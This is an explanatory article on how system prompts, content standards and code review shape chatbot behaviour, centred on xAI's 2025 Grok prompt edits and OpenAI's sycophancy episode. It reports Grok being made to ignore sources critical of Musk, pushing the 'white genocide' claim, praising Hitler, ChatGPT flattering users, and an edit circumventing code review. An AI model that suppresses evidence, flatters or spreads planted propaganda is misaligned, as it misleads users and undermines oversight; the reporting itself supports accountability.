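# Insider changes to chatbot behavior rules at xAI and Meta in 2025

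## What decides how a deployed chatbot behaves?

A chatbot's answers depend on its training, on written instructions that users normally never see, and on the software that joins the two. The company's employees can change most of this without any sign on the user's screen. In 2025, such changes at xAI and internal chatbot rules at Meta caused public controversies. xAI blamed employees for two edits to the instructions of its chatbot Grok. The first, in February, briefly blocked Grok from naming Elon Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. The second, in May, dictated "a specific response on a political topic", according to a company statement quoted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). In July, Grok praised Hitler after changes that xAI itself had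 made. In August, Reuters revealed internal Meta standards that permitted romantic chats with children.

xAI is Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company; it merged with his rocket company SpaceX in early 2026 and has gone by the name SpaceXAI since July of that year, as Moon (2026), in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, reported. X, the social network once named Twitter, has belonged to xAI since 2025. Grok is xAI's chatbot, which people use in its own app or through the @grok bot, an account on X that replies publicly when a user tags it. Meta AI is the assistant of Meta Platforms, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp.

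### From training to the finished answer

Both chatbots run on a large language model, a program that computes a likely continuation of a text, piece by piece. It responds according to its model weights, which are billions of numbers. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) describes how developers set these weights. The model first learns to predict the next fragment of text in very large collections. At that stage, it is likely to respond to a question about the capital of France with another question, perhaps about the capital of Germany. Developers then train it on questions paired with good responses, and a few thousand pairs are enough for it to follow instructions on subjects the pairs don't cover. After that, people rank several answers to the same question, and developers adjust the weights to make highly ranked kinds of answer more likely.

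Companies tell those people what a good answer is through content standards, which are internal written rules on which chatbot outputs are acceptable. Meta's ran to more than 200 pages and set out what "staff and contractors should treat as acceptable chatbot behaviors", in the Reuters wording that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes. A policy employee writes a rule, contractors apply it to large numbers of sample answers, and a later round of training slightly adjusts the model's weights to reflect their judgments. This process is slow, but the rule then affects every product that uses the model, and nobody can remove it by deleting a line.

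A system prompt is text that the operator places before every conversation to tell the model how to behave. It doesn't change the model's weights. Often several parties write it. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) describes a stack in which the model's developer supplies base instructions and the company that builds an application adds its own, often without seeing what the others wrote. The user doesn't see any of these instructions.

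If the chatbot searches the web, software adds the results to the same text, usually with instructions on how to use them, so the text can include words written by strangers. In July 2025, xAI explained in a statement that Willison reproduced that users had asked its model Grok 4 for its surname. Grok 4 had none, so it ran a search and gave an offensive name from a viral meme. xAI edited the system prompt in response.

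Ordinary computer code puts all these parts together. SpaceXAI now lists the prompts for the Grok assistant and the @grok bot in xAI's public repository on GitHub, a code-hosting site. The prompts are largely templates, meaning text with gaps that code fills in and conditions that it checks for each conversation. A programmer can therefore change what the model receives without editing the prompt's wording, for instance by including a paragraph for one product and leaving it out for another. Filters are the last part. Some block a request before it reaches the model, and others, called output filters, stop or alter an answer before it reaches the user.

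The arrangement differs from company to company, but this is the usual pattern:

| Layer | Who typically edits it | When an edit takes effect | Whom it reaches | What record it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Research and training teams | After new training and testing, often weeks or more | Users of every product built on the model | Training logs and saved versions, which few people can interpret |
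| Examples and ratings under content standards | Policy, legal and engineering staff write the rules; contractors apply them | At the next round of training | The same users, once training is complete | Drafts, approvals and the ratings themselves |
| System prompt | An engineer or product manager with access | Within minutes or hours | Every new conversation in that product | An entry in the version history, if the company keeps one |
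| Search instructions and results | Product engineers; outside websites supply the results | Within minutes or hours; results change on their own | People whose questions trigger a search | A version history for the instructions, often nothing for the results |
| Assembling code | Software engineers | At the next software release, often the same day | Everyone whose conversation passes through it | Version history with author and approver |
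| Output filters | Safety teams | Minutes for a word list, longer for a trained filter | Everyone who uses the product | Settings and logs of blocked answers |

A company can change a chatbot's system prompt faster than it can replace the model, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT in the spring of 2025. An update to its model GPT-4o, which OpenAI finished rolling out on Friday, April 25, made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that staff changed the system prompt late on Sunday night, which quickly removed much of the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours even though that model already existed and needed no training. New versions took longer, and OpenAI had made only five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year. The prompt edit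 was also far cheaper, since it needed no training run, no contractors and no new model to test. It still reached as many people as a model update would, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million.

### One added line

Marlow Cycles, an invented bicycle shop, rents a model from a large developer to run an assistant on its website. When a customer asks which lock to buy, the shop's software combines the shop's system prompt and the customer's question into one text, with markers separating the two, before the model starts its reply. One day, an employee adds a sentence to the system prompt.

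| Part of the assembled text, in order | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | You are the assistant of Marlow Cycles. Answer questions about our products politely and briefly. | You are the assistant of Marlow Cycles. Answer questions about our products politely and briefly. When a customer asks about locks, recommend the Corvid U-lock first. |
| Detail filled in by code | Today is Monday. | Today is Tuesday. |
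| Search instruction and results | Use only the products listed here. Corvid U-lock, $60. Heron chain, $45. Wren cable, $15. | Use only the products listed here. Corvid U-lock, $60. Heron chain, $45. Wren cable, $15. |
| Customer's question | Which lock should I buy for a city bike? | Which lock should I buy for a city bike? |

On Monday, the chatbot might compare the three locks and choose the chain as the best value, while on Tuesday it starts its answer with the Corvid. The customer typed the same words both times and cannot tell that the shop added a sentence to its part of the text. If the employee deletes that sentence, the chatbot returns to Monday's behavior at the next question. The sentence may also have side effects that the employee didn't foresee. For example, a customer who writes that she is locked out of her account could get a recommendation for a U-lock.

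### How far prompts shift the answers

Neumann and colleagues measured how a model's writing changes when a fact about the user is stated in the system prompt instead of by the user. They tested six commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using 50 descriptions of people, such as "socialist" or "Christian". Either the system prompt or the user told the model which kind of person it was talking to. For each kind of audience, each model wrote 200 words about each of the 50 groups, and a separate program scored the negative sentiment in the text. For each group described, the researchers subtracted the lowest score across audiences from the highest, then averaged these differences.

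That spread was wider under the system prompt by 0.335 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.197 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 0.127 for GPT-4o, with practically no difference for the small GPT-4o-mini (−0.003). Claude 3.5 Sonnet described centrists as defenders of an unjust status quo when the system prompt named a socialist, and as people without courage when it named a nationalist. When the users introduced themselves, both got nearly the same bland description. In a second experiment, the models ranked four cases by priority in 40 scenarios, and the system prompt again usually moved the ranking further from the baseline than the user's message did. However, the system prompt also told the model to answer in a way "true to the nature of this identity", and the user's message contained no such request, so some of the gap may come from the extra instruction rather than from where the identity was stated. The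 result is still evidence that two sentences from an operator can change a model's answers.

A more recent experiment separates two effects that are easy to confuse. If a new prompt makes a model refuse more dangerous requests, the model may have become better at recognizing them, or it may simply be refusing more of everything. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, put 72 system prompts in front of the same test requests and ran them on 13 models. They borrowed two measures from the psychology of perception. With H for the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses, FA for the share of safe ones that it refuses, and z for the function that converts a share into a position on the normal curve, the measures are

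d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

A prompt mostly sets how readily a model refuses, while training determines how well it separates safe requests from unsafe ones. A higher d′ means better separation, and a lower c means that the model refuses more readily. The average c was 0.553 with prompts that asked for direct answers and 0.302 with prompts that asked for refusals, and it was lower with the refusal prompts in all 13 models. For a model with a d′ of 2.4, close to the averages in the study, the formulas turn that shift into a rise from about 74% to 82% in refusals of unsafe requests, and from about 4% to 7% in refusals of safe ones. Making the instructions more precise also lowered c but hardly changed d′. Differences in d′ came overwhelmingly from the choice of model.

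The prompts had a partial effect. Prompts that asked for refusals raised the refusal rate from 15.5% to 20.8% of responses, and prompts that asked for clarifying questions raised the rate of those from 32.3% to 47.4%. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because a small language model sorted the responses, and a human checker agreed with the final labels on only 72 of 105. The newest models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, received only 28 to 30 requests per prompt.

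*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports that an ideological persona in the system prompt accounted for between 11% and 25% of the variation in five models' political stances. Outsiders can detect such shifts. In *Don't Change My View*, Kröger and Barkett (2025) asked models the same general questions under a neutral prompt and a slanted one, converted the answers into numerical vectors, and tested whether the two sets differed by more than chance. The test was right in 95% to 100% of cases, including a comparison of Grok 4's published prompt with a version the researchers had altered. But it shows only that something changed, and even a typing error in the prompt can trigger a positive result.

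### Where prompts fall short

A model's training can work against its instructions. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (Mu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) found that models often fail to apply the rules in their system prompts or to resolve conflicts between what the operator and the user want. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) covers odd habits that models pick up from their training data. Giving Claude models Anthropic's published system prompts made those habits much rarer but did not eliminate them.

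The New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok under the successive system prompts that xAI had used, as The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes. By July 11, 2025, answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). Musk had complained that Grok was too "woke", so the leftward shifts were the opposite of what he wanted.

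The wording of a system prompt can also have effects its writer didn't intend. When ChatGPT began to flatter people, an OpenAI employee at first pointed to the system prompt, which he said had "unintended behavior effects". Willison (2025) published the old and new versions, and the old one did tell the model to adapt to the user's tone. Three days later, OpenAI gave a longer account that mostly blamed training, particularly a new signal that rewarded answers users had given a thumbs-up. Both may have contributed, but outsiders had little chance of finding out, which Timoneda considers normal because developers disclose only part of the process.

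A written standard also doesn't ensure that a model will follow it. OpenAI's public rules for its models, the Model Spec, already had a section against sycophancy, the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler told Fortune (2025). The company still trained and released a model that violated it.

### Code review

Software companies have long used code review for changes that are quick to make and reach everyone at once. A programmer proposes a change, and it goes live only after a second person has read the exact lines that differ and approved them. The second reader catches mistakes. If the system enforces the rule and nobody has access that bypasses it, review also prevents any employee, whether careless, angry or under outside pressure, from altering the product alone. The process records who proposed the change, who approved it and when.

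A system prompt is plain text. A company can store it with its code and require the same review for changes, or leave it in a settings page where anyone with the password can rewrite it. A prompt change has the same consequences for users as a software change, so the case for reviewing it is at least as strong. Publishing the prompt is a weaker substitute for review, because the public copy is only as reliable as the procedure for updating it. Willison noted that xAI was still updating its repository by hand in July 2025.

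Review stops an edit that one person slips in, but it does much less against a change that the head of the company wants, because the reviewer works for him too. It can also pass a bad decision that everybody made in good faith. The OpenAI update that made its model flatter users went through formal evaluations, hands-on testing and a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company weighed their impressions against the good test results and released the update.

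## What were the two changes to Grok that xAI blamed on employees?

In February 2025, an xAI employee added an instruction to Grok's prompts, and xAI said the colleagues who reviewed the code overlooked it. In May, somebody altered the prompt of the @grok bot, and xAI said the edit bypassed its review process. The company undid both edits soon after users noticed them. It named no one in either case, and many people suspected that Musk was behind the changes.

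### February: a line in the search instructions

xAI released Grok 3, its most advanced model at the time, in the week of February 17, 2025. Musk promoted it as "maximally truth-seeking", but within days users were posting answers that embarrassed him. Grok told some of them that Musk and Trump deserved the death penalty, as Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reported. Igor Babuschkin, the xAI cofounder who led its engineering, called this a "really terrible and bad failure". xAI added a line to the prompt that stopped Grok from commenting on the death penalty and promised a permanent fix once it had found the cause, according to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Grok Grok* (2025) that slightly rewording the question was enough to get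 past such a patch.

Users also asked Grok who spread the most misinformation on X, and it named Musk and Trump. On February 23, an X user who goes by Wyatt Walls posted screenshots of a new instruction for Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation".

The line was in the part of the prompt that deals with search results, as Walls wrote in a post that Latin Times (2025) reproduced, so it applied when Grok looked for sources to answer a question. One such source could have been a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which eWeek mentions. The group had counted at least 87 posts by Musk with claims about US elections that fact-checkers rated false or misleading. Under the new instruction, Grok had to ignore that report when writing its answer. The line removed evidence without requiring Grok to praise Musk or deny anything,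 and a user who saw only the answer couldn't tell that anything was missing.

Babuschkin confirmed that Grok had temporarily withheld such sources. Despite the block, Walls got Grok to criticize both Musk and Trump. VentureBeat quoted the answer, which told them they had "megaphones bigger than most". Grok could probably still do this because the edit did not change the model weights, so it could draw on whatever it had learned about the two men in training.

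Babuschkin said that xAI "immediately reverted" the instruction once people pointed it out. His quoted posts don't include the time of the original edit, so it's unclear how long the instruction was in place. When Futurism repeated the question after the removal, Grok again said, with caveats, that Musk is often named as a spreader of disinformation. Its instructions no longer mentioned ignoring sources.

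By April 13, both Grok 2 and Grok 3 had stopped giving those answers and were replying that the biggest spreader was hard to identify, even when The Decoder rephrased the question. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) later reported that, according to xAI, the prompt had not changed. The outlet suspected further training or some other hidden control. Its test shows that deleting the line didn't guarantee the old behavior, but it doesn't establish that anyone intended the shift, since new search results or an ordinary model update could also have softened the answers.

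### What Babuschkin said, and whether a rule existed

In a series of posts on X, Babuschkin told critics that they were making too much of "an employee pushing a change to the prompt that they thought would help". He said the employee had seen the negative posts about Grok's answers and had not asked anyone at the company for confirmation. In another post, he said the employee had previously worked at OpenAI and "hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He also wrote, "Elon was not involved at any point." Willison noted that Babuschkin had deleted at least one of these posts by July 2025.

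Journalists soon used stronger words than Babuschkin had. Nolan called the employee "rogue" and the change "unapproved", and after the May incident The Decoder wrote as if xAI had blamed an "unauthorized modification" both times. In the posts that the press quoted, Babuschkin did not call the February edit unauthorized or a violation of policy. He said that it was "obviously not in line with our values" and that he wished the employee had "talked to me or asked for confirmation" first. A manager might say this about poor judgment. If the employee had broken a rule, Babuschkin had good reason to say so, because it would have helped the company's case.

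He also said that code reviewers had missed the change, according to eWeek. The Decoder adds that it slipped through review before a larger update went live. These details are hard to reconcile with an employee acting entirely alone. The employee may have put the line into a bundle of other changes, which a colleague approved without noticing the line or without seeing a problem with it. In that case, the employee went through xAI's review process and the process failed. Or xAI may have reviewed ordinary code without requiring anyone to look closely at the wording of prompts.

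Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, asked, "People can make changes to Grok's system prompt without review?" Another X user replied that of course they couldn't and that Babuschkin was doing damage control. Neither offered evidence, and De Kraker's surprise could mean that he remembered stricter practices or that he found the story hard to believe. By Babuschkin's account, the February edit went through a weak review, or through none that applied to it, and nothing he said shows that anyone got around a rule.

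The employee's past at OpenAI doesn't explain much either. Blaming someone from OpenAI suited xAI, since Musk had cofounded OpenAI, left in 2018 and feuded with its leaders for years. Unfamiliarity with xAI's culture could explain why a new recruit wrote the line, but not why it reached the public. Mowshowitz objected that xAI was letting people who had not yet understood its culture push a new system prompt on their own.

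### May: South Africa in every other answer

The "white genocide" claim is that there is a campaign to exterminate South Africa's white people, especially farmers. The Atlantic's *The Day Grok Told Everyone About ‘White Genocide’* (2025) explains that there has never been good evidence of one. Some attackers have killed white farmers for racial reasons, but such killings are not a disproportionate share of the murders in a very violent country. Musk, who grew up in South Africa, had been posting about the claim since 2023. In March 2025 he wrote that a major South African party was "actively promoting white genocide", and Grok called his assertions "inaccurate" and "misleading".

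By mid-May the subject was in the news because the Trump administration had just admitted dozens of white South Africans as refugees. On Tuesday, May 13, Musk shared a video of white crosses beside a road and commented, "So many crosses". The person who posted the video claimed that each cross stood for a murdered white farmer. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* reports that when users asked Grok whether this was true, it answered that the crosses commemorate murdered farmers of any race.

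Someone changed the @grok bot's prompt early the next morning. xAI gave the time as "approximately 3:15 AM PST" on May 14, which the press took to mean 3:15 in California. Taken literally, 3:15 PST would be 4:15 in California, which was on daylight time.

During the day, users who tagged Grok under all kinds of posts got replies about South Africa. When a baseball podcast asked for shortstop Gunnar Henderson's statistics, Grok supplied them and then immediately began discussing attacks on white farmers, 404 Media reported. When asked to analyze a video of a small pig, it brought up farm murders and "Kill the Boer", an anti-apartheid song whose title refers to Afrikaners. Under a post about enterprise software, Grok compared switching systems to swapping a Lego castle for wooden blocks and then changed the subject to South Africa, according to TechCentral. When users complained that Grok was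 off topic, it apologized and often returned to South Africa in the same reply.

The replies stopped within hours, and many were deleted. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, as Platformer noted, and then posted a statement late on Thursday, May 15.

Grok mostly hedged when it wrote about South Africa. Its Henderson reply mentioned groups that see racial motives in the murders, but said that official data treat the murders as part of broader crime and that mainstream analyses find no conclusive evidence of genocide. In the software thread, it wrote that courts and analysts deny the genocide claim while "some groups insist it's real". The edit made Grok raise the topic constantly but was much less effective at making it take a side, and Grok told many X users that the claim was unproven. Its tone had shifted since March, when it flatly contradicted Musk on the same point,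 but its training seems to have kept it from endorsing the claim outright.

### How one instruction could reach unrelated replies

xAI confirmed that someone had edited the prompt to get a particular political response, but its statement didn't include the altered text or explain why the topic turned up under posts about baseball. The rest of the explanation is inference, though the experts who offered it were largely in agreement.

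The model receives the @grok bot's prompt, the user's question, and the post or thread in which the user tagged the bot as a single text. It has no separate step for deciding whether a paragraph of the prompt applies to the question. It has only learned in training to give weight to instructions, so a forceful paragraph on one subject can influence a reply about anything. Questions to the @grok bot also tend to be short, so a long political instruction could make up much of the text.

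The instruction at Marlow Cycles, the invented bicycle shop, began "When a customer asks about locks". If the employee had left out that condition and only told the assistant to recommend the Corvid U-lock, the assistant might well have recommended it to a customer asking about opening hours too. Whoever edited Grok's prompt may have made this kind of mistake.

One of the stranger replies supports the idea. A user asked who was sitting next to the actor Timothée Chalamet in a photo from a basketball game. The Atlantic reported that Grok answered that "the post discusses South African politics", although neither the post nor the photo had anything to do with the country. This would make sense if text about South Africa was next to the question and the model treated it as part of the post.

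Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, reached a similar conclusion before xAI commented. He told 404 Media that someone was probably just adding a block of text about "white genocide" in front of whatever people asked. He argued that a more careful change to the model's weights would have affected only relevant questions and taken much longer. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech also pointed to the system prompt. He said models can react unpredictably to hidden instructions, particularly when those instructions conflict with others from the platform or the user. If that was the cause, xAI had not tested the change enough before it went live.

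Riedl and The Atlantic also considered other causes. The last column of this table weighs them against the timing and xAI's later statement.

| Possible cause | How it would reach unrelated questions | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| An edit to the system prompt | The added text precedes every question | Well: it can start and stop within minutes, and xAI confirmed such an edit |
| Further training on new examples | The model learns a pattern too strongly and applies it everywhere | Poorly: training takes longer, and xAI mentioned none |
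| Amplifying a concept inside the model | The concept colors every answer | Poorly: it takes much more preparation than a text edit |
| Posts from X that Grok retrieves as it answers | Popular posts on South Africa end up among its sources | Poorly: a search about a pig or a shortstop would rarely return them |

The idea of an amplified concept comes from a 2024 experiment by the AI company Anthropic. Its researchers found the pattern of activity in their model Claude that corresponds to the Golden Gate Bridge and amplified it. The resulting chatbot recommended spending $10 on the bridge toll. The Grok replies resembled this, and Riedl said nobody does such a thing by accident. But Platformer pointed out that Anthropic first had to find the pattern, which takes far more work than typing a sentence into a prompt.

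It is unclear whether the person who edited the prompt wanted the topic to appear everywhere. Futurism reported that Grok gave the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci what it presented as the edited text, including an order to reflect the claim "even if the query is unrelated". Tufekci warned that Grok might have made this up. If the wording was real, Grok was following its instructions, and the spread was deliberate or at least reckless. Otherwise, the spread was probably an accident. The investor Paul Graham thought the replies looked like "the sort of buggy behavior you get from a recently applied patch", according to UnHerd. One theory online was that a developer had noticed the many questions about South Africa and told Grok to treat the topic as controversial instead of dismissing it, and that Grok took this far too literally.

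In an accident of this kind, only the reach of the edit would be unintended. Somebody still chose to tell the chatbot what to say about South Africa, and xAI's description rules out a purely technical fault.

### The answers about the Holocaust

On May 15, the day after the replies about South Africa, Grok cast doubt on how many Jews the Nazis murdered. It treated the figure of six million, which extensive historical evidence supports, as a claim from "mainstream" sources and warned that "numbers can be manipulated for political narratives".

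Reports disagree about whether xAI explained this answer. On May 19, The Decoder wrote that the company had not clarified whether it was related to the unauthorized change. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that xAI attributed the answer to that change. The article doesn't quote xAI about this, so the attribution is less certain than the company's account of the South African replies.

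The Decoder suggested how one edit could have produced both. If the altered prompt told Grok to distrust "mainstream narratives" and established data in general, Grok may have applied that distrust to the Holocaust too, probably without anyone intending it. This is plausible, since a general instruction to be skeptical doesn't exempt well-documented facts. But the suggestion relies in part on the text that Grok gave Tufekci.

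The dates also make it unclear whether the edit caused the Holocaust answer, which came a day after the replies about South Africa had ended on May 14. Either some of the altered text was still in place on May 15, or the answer had another cause, such as an older instruction or Grok's training. xAI's statement includes the time of the edit but not of its reversal. By May 21, Grok was again relying on mainstream academic sources for questions about both subjects.

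### The company's account of the May edit

xAI's explanation in May was both stricter and vaguer than Babuschkin's in February. It was stricter because the company now spoke of an "unauthorized modification" that "violated xAI's internal policies and core values". It also wrote, "Our existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented in this incident", as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes it. So by May, at the latest, xAI had a review that explicitly covered prompts, and somebody had avoided it. If this is true, the May edit was a breach of the rules in a way that the February edit, as far as anyone has shown, was not.

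Babuschkin had described a person with a motive and a previous employer, but xAI's May statement doesn't say who made the change. It says that a modification "was made" and that the process "was circumvented". It mentions employees only afterwards, when it promises checks to ensure that "employees can't modify the prompt without review". Newsday (2025) and many other outlets reported that an xAI employee had made the change. This was a reasonable inference, and xAI did not correct it. Gizmodo found the wording suspicious and guessed that the company avoided the word "employee" because the person responsible was its owner.

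xAI also left out how the review failed. The person might have had the right to publish changes directly, or might have used a settings page that the review didn't cover, or might have persuaded a colleague to approve something unread. Each of these would call for a different repair. The company promised additional checks, public prompts and round-the-clock monitoring without saying which gap they were supposed to close.

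### Was it Musk?

People immediately suspected Musk because he had been promoting the claim that Grok began to repeat. Grok had corrected him on it in March, and on May 13, hours before the edit, it also contradicted the video he had just shared. The Atlantic noted that on the morning after Grok stopped repeating the claim, Musk shared several more posts about discrimination and violence against Afrikaners. He had also said he was removing the "woke mind virus" from Grok.

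Gizmodo guessed that what happened with Grok was similar to an episode at Twitter in February 2023, which Platformer had first reported. A post by President Biden about the Super Bowl had reached 29 million views, and Musk's had reached 9 million. Musk flew back to Twitter's headquarters in San Francisco and demanded changes to the algorithm, after which his posts flooded users' feeds. The episode shows that Musk was willing to have engineers change a product used by millions because of a personal grievance, but it isn't evidence that he did so on May 14.

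The hour of the change is weak evidence about who was responsible. Some people joked that it pointed to Musk, who often posts in the middle of the night. He was traveling in the Middle East with Trump at the time, and it was early afternoon in Qatar, where his plane was about to land, but he could have sent a message from anywhere. Engineers at AI companies also work odd hours.

Gizmodo conceded that "we don't have proof that Musk was involved" and said xAI workers may have seen Grok fact-check their boss about South Africa and decided on their own to tilt it in his favor. Mowshowitz had already proposed the same explanation for the February edit, in which an employee had tried to protect Musk from criticism spreading on X. He called it "anticipatory compliance to perceived executive intent", where employees do what they think the boss wants before he asks. He thought the employee had absorbed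 xAI's culture.

This explanation requires no secret order, and it fits how xAI was working. When Grok gave embarrassing answers about the death penalty, the company patched the prompt within days. An employee who saw this could easily have concluded that adding a quick line to the prompt was the normal remedy for answers Musk would dislike. Written guidance supported the same conclusion. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* recalls that Business Insider had seen internal documents telling the people who label Grok's training data to mark examples of "woke ideology". Babuschkin's statement that Musk was not involved could therefore be true even if Musk's known wishes were the reason for the February edit.

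Mowshowitz also raised a less charitable possibility, which he called the default assumption, that Musk or another leader had demanded an immediate fix and there was no good way to provide one in time. He gave xAI credit for admitting and reversing the change instead of denying everything. But he asked whether anyone would have accepted the same excuse from OpenAI if its prompt had forbidden criticism of its chief executive, Sam Altman, or of Joe Biden. Probably few would have, which is a good reason to distrust such a convenient explanation but doesn't make it false.

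The statement of May 15 does little to show which of these versions is correct. A person might bypass code review out of conviction, to please the boss, or because the boss ordered the change made immediately. In all three cases the change lacks approval through code review, and xAI could truthfully have used the same words. A company would be unlikely to accuse its own owner of violating its "core values", so people who trust xAI can take the statement as a sign that Musk gave no order. Those who don't trust xAI will reply that it would have published the same statement to protect him.

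The clumsiness of the edit also doesn't show whether someone else prompted it. Guzdial said that someone had clearly rolled it out "quickly and haphazardly", but an engineer might do that while working alone at night or after receiving an angry message.

Babuschkin's account of the February change is the more likely one in its main points. He described the edit within a day, confirmed what the instruction did and gave a motive that matches the events of that week. Only his word supports his assurance about Musk. There is much less evidence about the May change. It is well established that someone with access to the @grok bot's prompt added a political instruction, and that xAI had reversed it by the time of its statement. xAI claims that this person acted without the required review, and nobody has contradicted that. Attributing the change to a lone employee, or to Musk, is conjecture.

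xAI could have narrowed this down easily. A version history would normally show which account changed the prompt, and the company said that it had conducted "a thorough investigation". It could have published the altered text, the editor's role and the way around the review without giving a name. Even that might not have revealed a phone call or a private message from above. The critics, for their part, have a motive and a precedent. They have not produced a message, a witness or a log that connects Musk to either edit.

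What happened to the two people is just as unclear. Babuschkin wrote of the February employee that "we love everyone on the team, and people make mistakes", which doesn't suggest a dismissal. The May statement mentions no consequences for anyone. In May 2026, PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's spicy mode as a risk* still used the company's phrase for the cause, "an unauthorised modification", and named no one.

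Court cases may reveal more about how xAI handled changes to Grok. Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reported that Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued the company in California in June 2026. Kim alleges that he repeatedly complained to his supervisors about Grok's safety and that xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present his concerns to its leadership. As reported, his complaint concerns the company's priorities in general, not who edited the prompt on May 14.

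## What happened when xAI itself changed Grok's instructions?

In early July 2025, xAI told Grok to treat media viewpoints as biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. Within days, the @grok bot praised Hitler. The company apologized and blamed old instructions that a software update had brought back. This time it didn't accuse an employee. xAI kept rewriting Grok's prompt that month, and some of Grok's answers changed soon after Musk publicly complained about them.

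### An improved Grok

In June, an X user criticized Grok for saying that violence by right-wing Americans "tends to be more deadly". Several studies support Grok's claim, according to The Decoder, but Musk accused the chatbot of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. On June 21 he asked X users for things that are "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" to train Grok on. Czopek (2025) reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that the replies included claims that exposure to secondhand smoke isn't real and that Covid vaccines had killed millions. It's unclear whether xAI used any of the replies.

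On July 4, Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly" and that users would notice a difference. Over the holiday weekend, xAI added lines to Grok's published system prompt. One told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and said it need not tell users this, according to MS NOW's *Elon Musk has created an AI monster*. Another told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, as long as it could substantiate them. Lucas Hansen, a cofounder of the AI education nonprofit CivAI, found this more aggressive than the version from two months earlier. The earlier version had only warned Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*.

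xAI posted these lines itself, so nobody had to extract them from the chatbot or wonder whether the company stood behind them. Who wrote them is less clear. Quiroz-Gutierrez could not establish whether Musk was driving the changes, but the new lines matched his complaint closely and he had announced the improvement himself. That improvement may also have included changes that xAI didn't publish, such as further training.

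Users soon noticed that Grok's answers had moved to the right. It told one user that electing more Democrats "would be detrimental", cited the conservative Heritage Foundation and mentioned "needed reforms like Project 2025", the foundation's program for a Republican presidency. When another user asked whether Musk had ever dealt with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, Grok answered in the first person, as if it were Musk, which neither of the new instructions explains.

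### Sixteen hours

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday, July 7, xAI updated what it called an "upstream code path" for the @grok bot, which is software that runs before the model starts to write. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes a company statement that the update unexpectedly added "a set of deprecated instructions" about how the bot should interpret users' posts. Deprecated instructions are ones that programmers have retired, or plan to retire, but haven't yet deleted. At the invented bicycle shop Marlow Cycles, the same accident would mean that the software started attaching last year's instructions to every question, although nobody had changed the current system prompt.

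The update was live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. Pacific time on July 8. That day, a troll account under the name Cindy Steinberg called the children who had died in a flood at a Christian summer camp in Texas "future fascists". Grok responded that people with surnames like Steinberg keep turning up in far-left activism, and it used the phrase "every damn time", which comes from an antisemitic meme. A user asked which 20th-century figure would be best suited to deal with the problem, and Grok chose Hitler. When someone asked why he would be effective, Grok answered that he would round people up, strip them of their rights and put them in camps. It also embraced the name "MechaHitler".

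xAI suspended the bot's replies that evening. Over the next few days, the public got three different explanations. Grok's own account called the posts "an unacceptable error from an earlier model iteration", but a chatbot has no reliable knowledge of the software it runs on. On July 9, Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate. Then, in the night of July 11 to 12, xAI apologized for the "horrific behavior" and blamed the code update.

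xAI also said in the statement that ablations, which are tests that remove parts of a system to see which part causes a behavior, had pointed to three instructions. The first began "You tell it like it is" and told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people. The second told it to reflect the tone, context and language of a post, and the third told it to reply "just like a human" and stay engaging. According to xAI's account, reproduced in Willison (2025), Grok had ignored its "core values" in some cases to engage the user, and had reinforced any hate speech already in the thread.

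This mechanism is plausible because an instruction to match a post's tone, though harmless when the post is about baseball, amounts to an instruction to write like a neo-Nazi when a neo-Nazi wrote the post. xAI said it had removed the old code and restructured the whole system, and it published the new prompt.

### Old lines, new lines or training

The timing supports xAI's explanation for the worst posts, since Grok praised Hitler on July 8, while the update was live. The explanation is also consistent with Willison's finding, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, that the line beginning "You tell it like it is" appears nowhere in the history of xAI's published prompts. xAI had been publishing prompts only since May, so a line retired before then would be missing even from a complete record. But because the line is missing, outsiders can't tell when xAI wrote it or repeat the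 company's tests, and xAI's statement listed the instructions it blamed without giving any test results.

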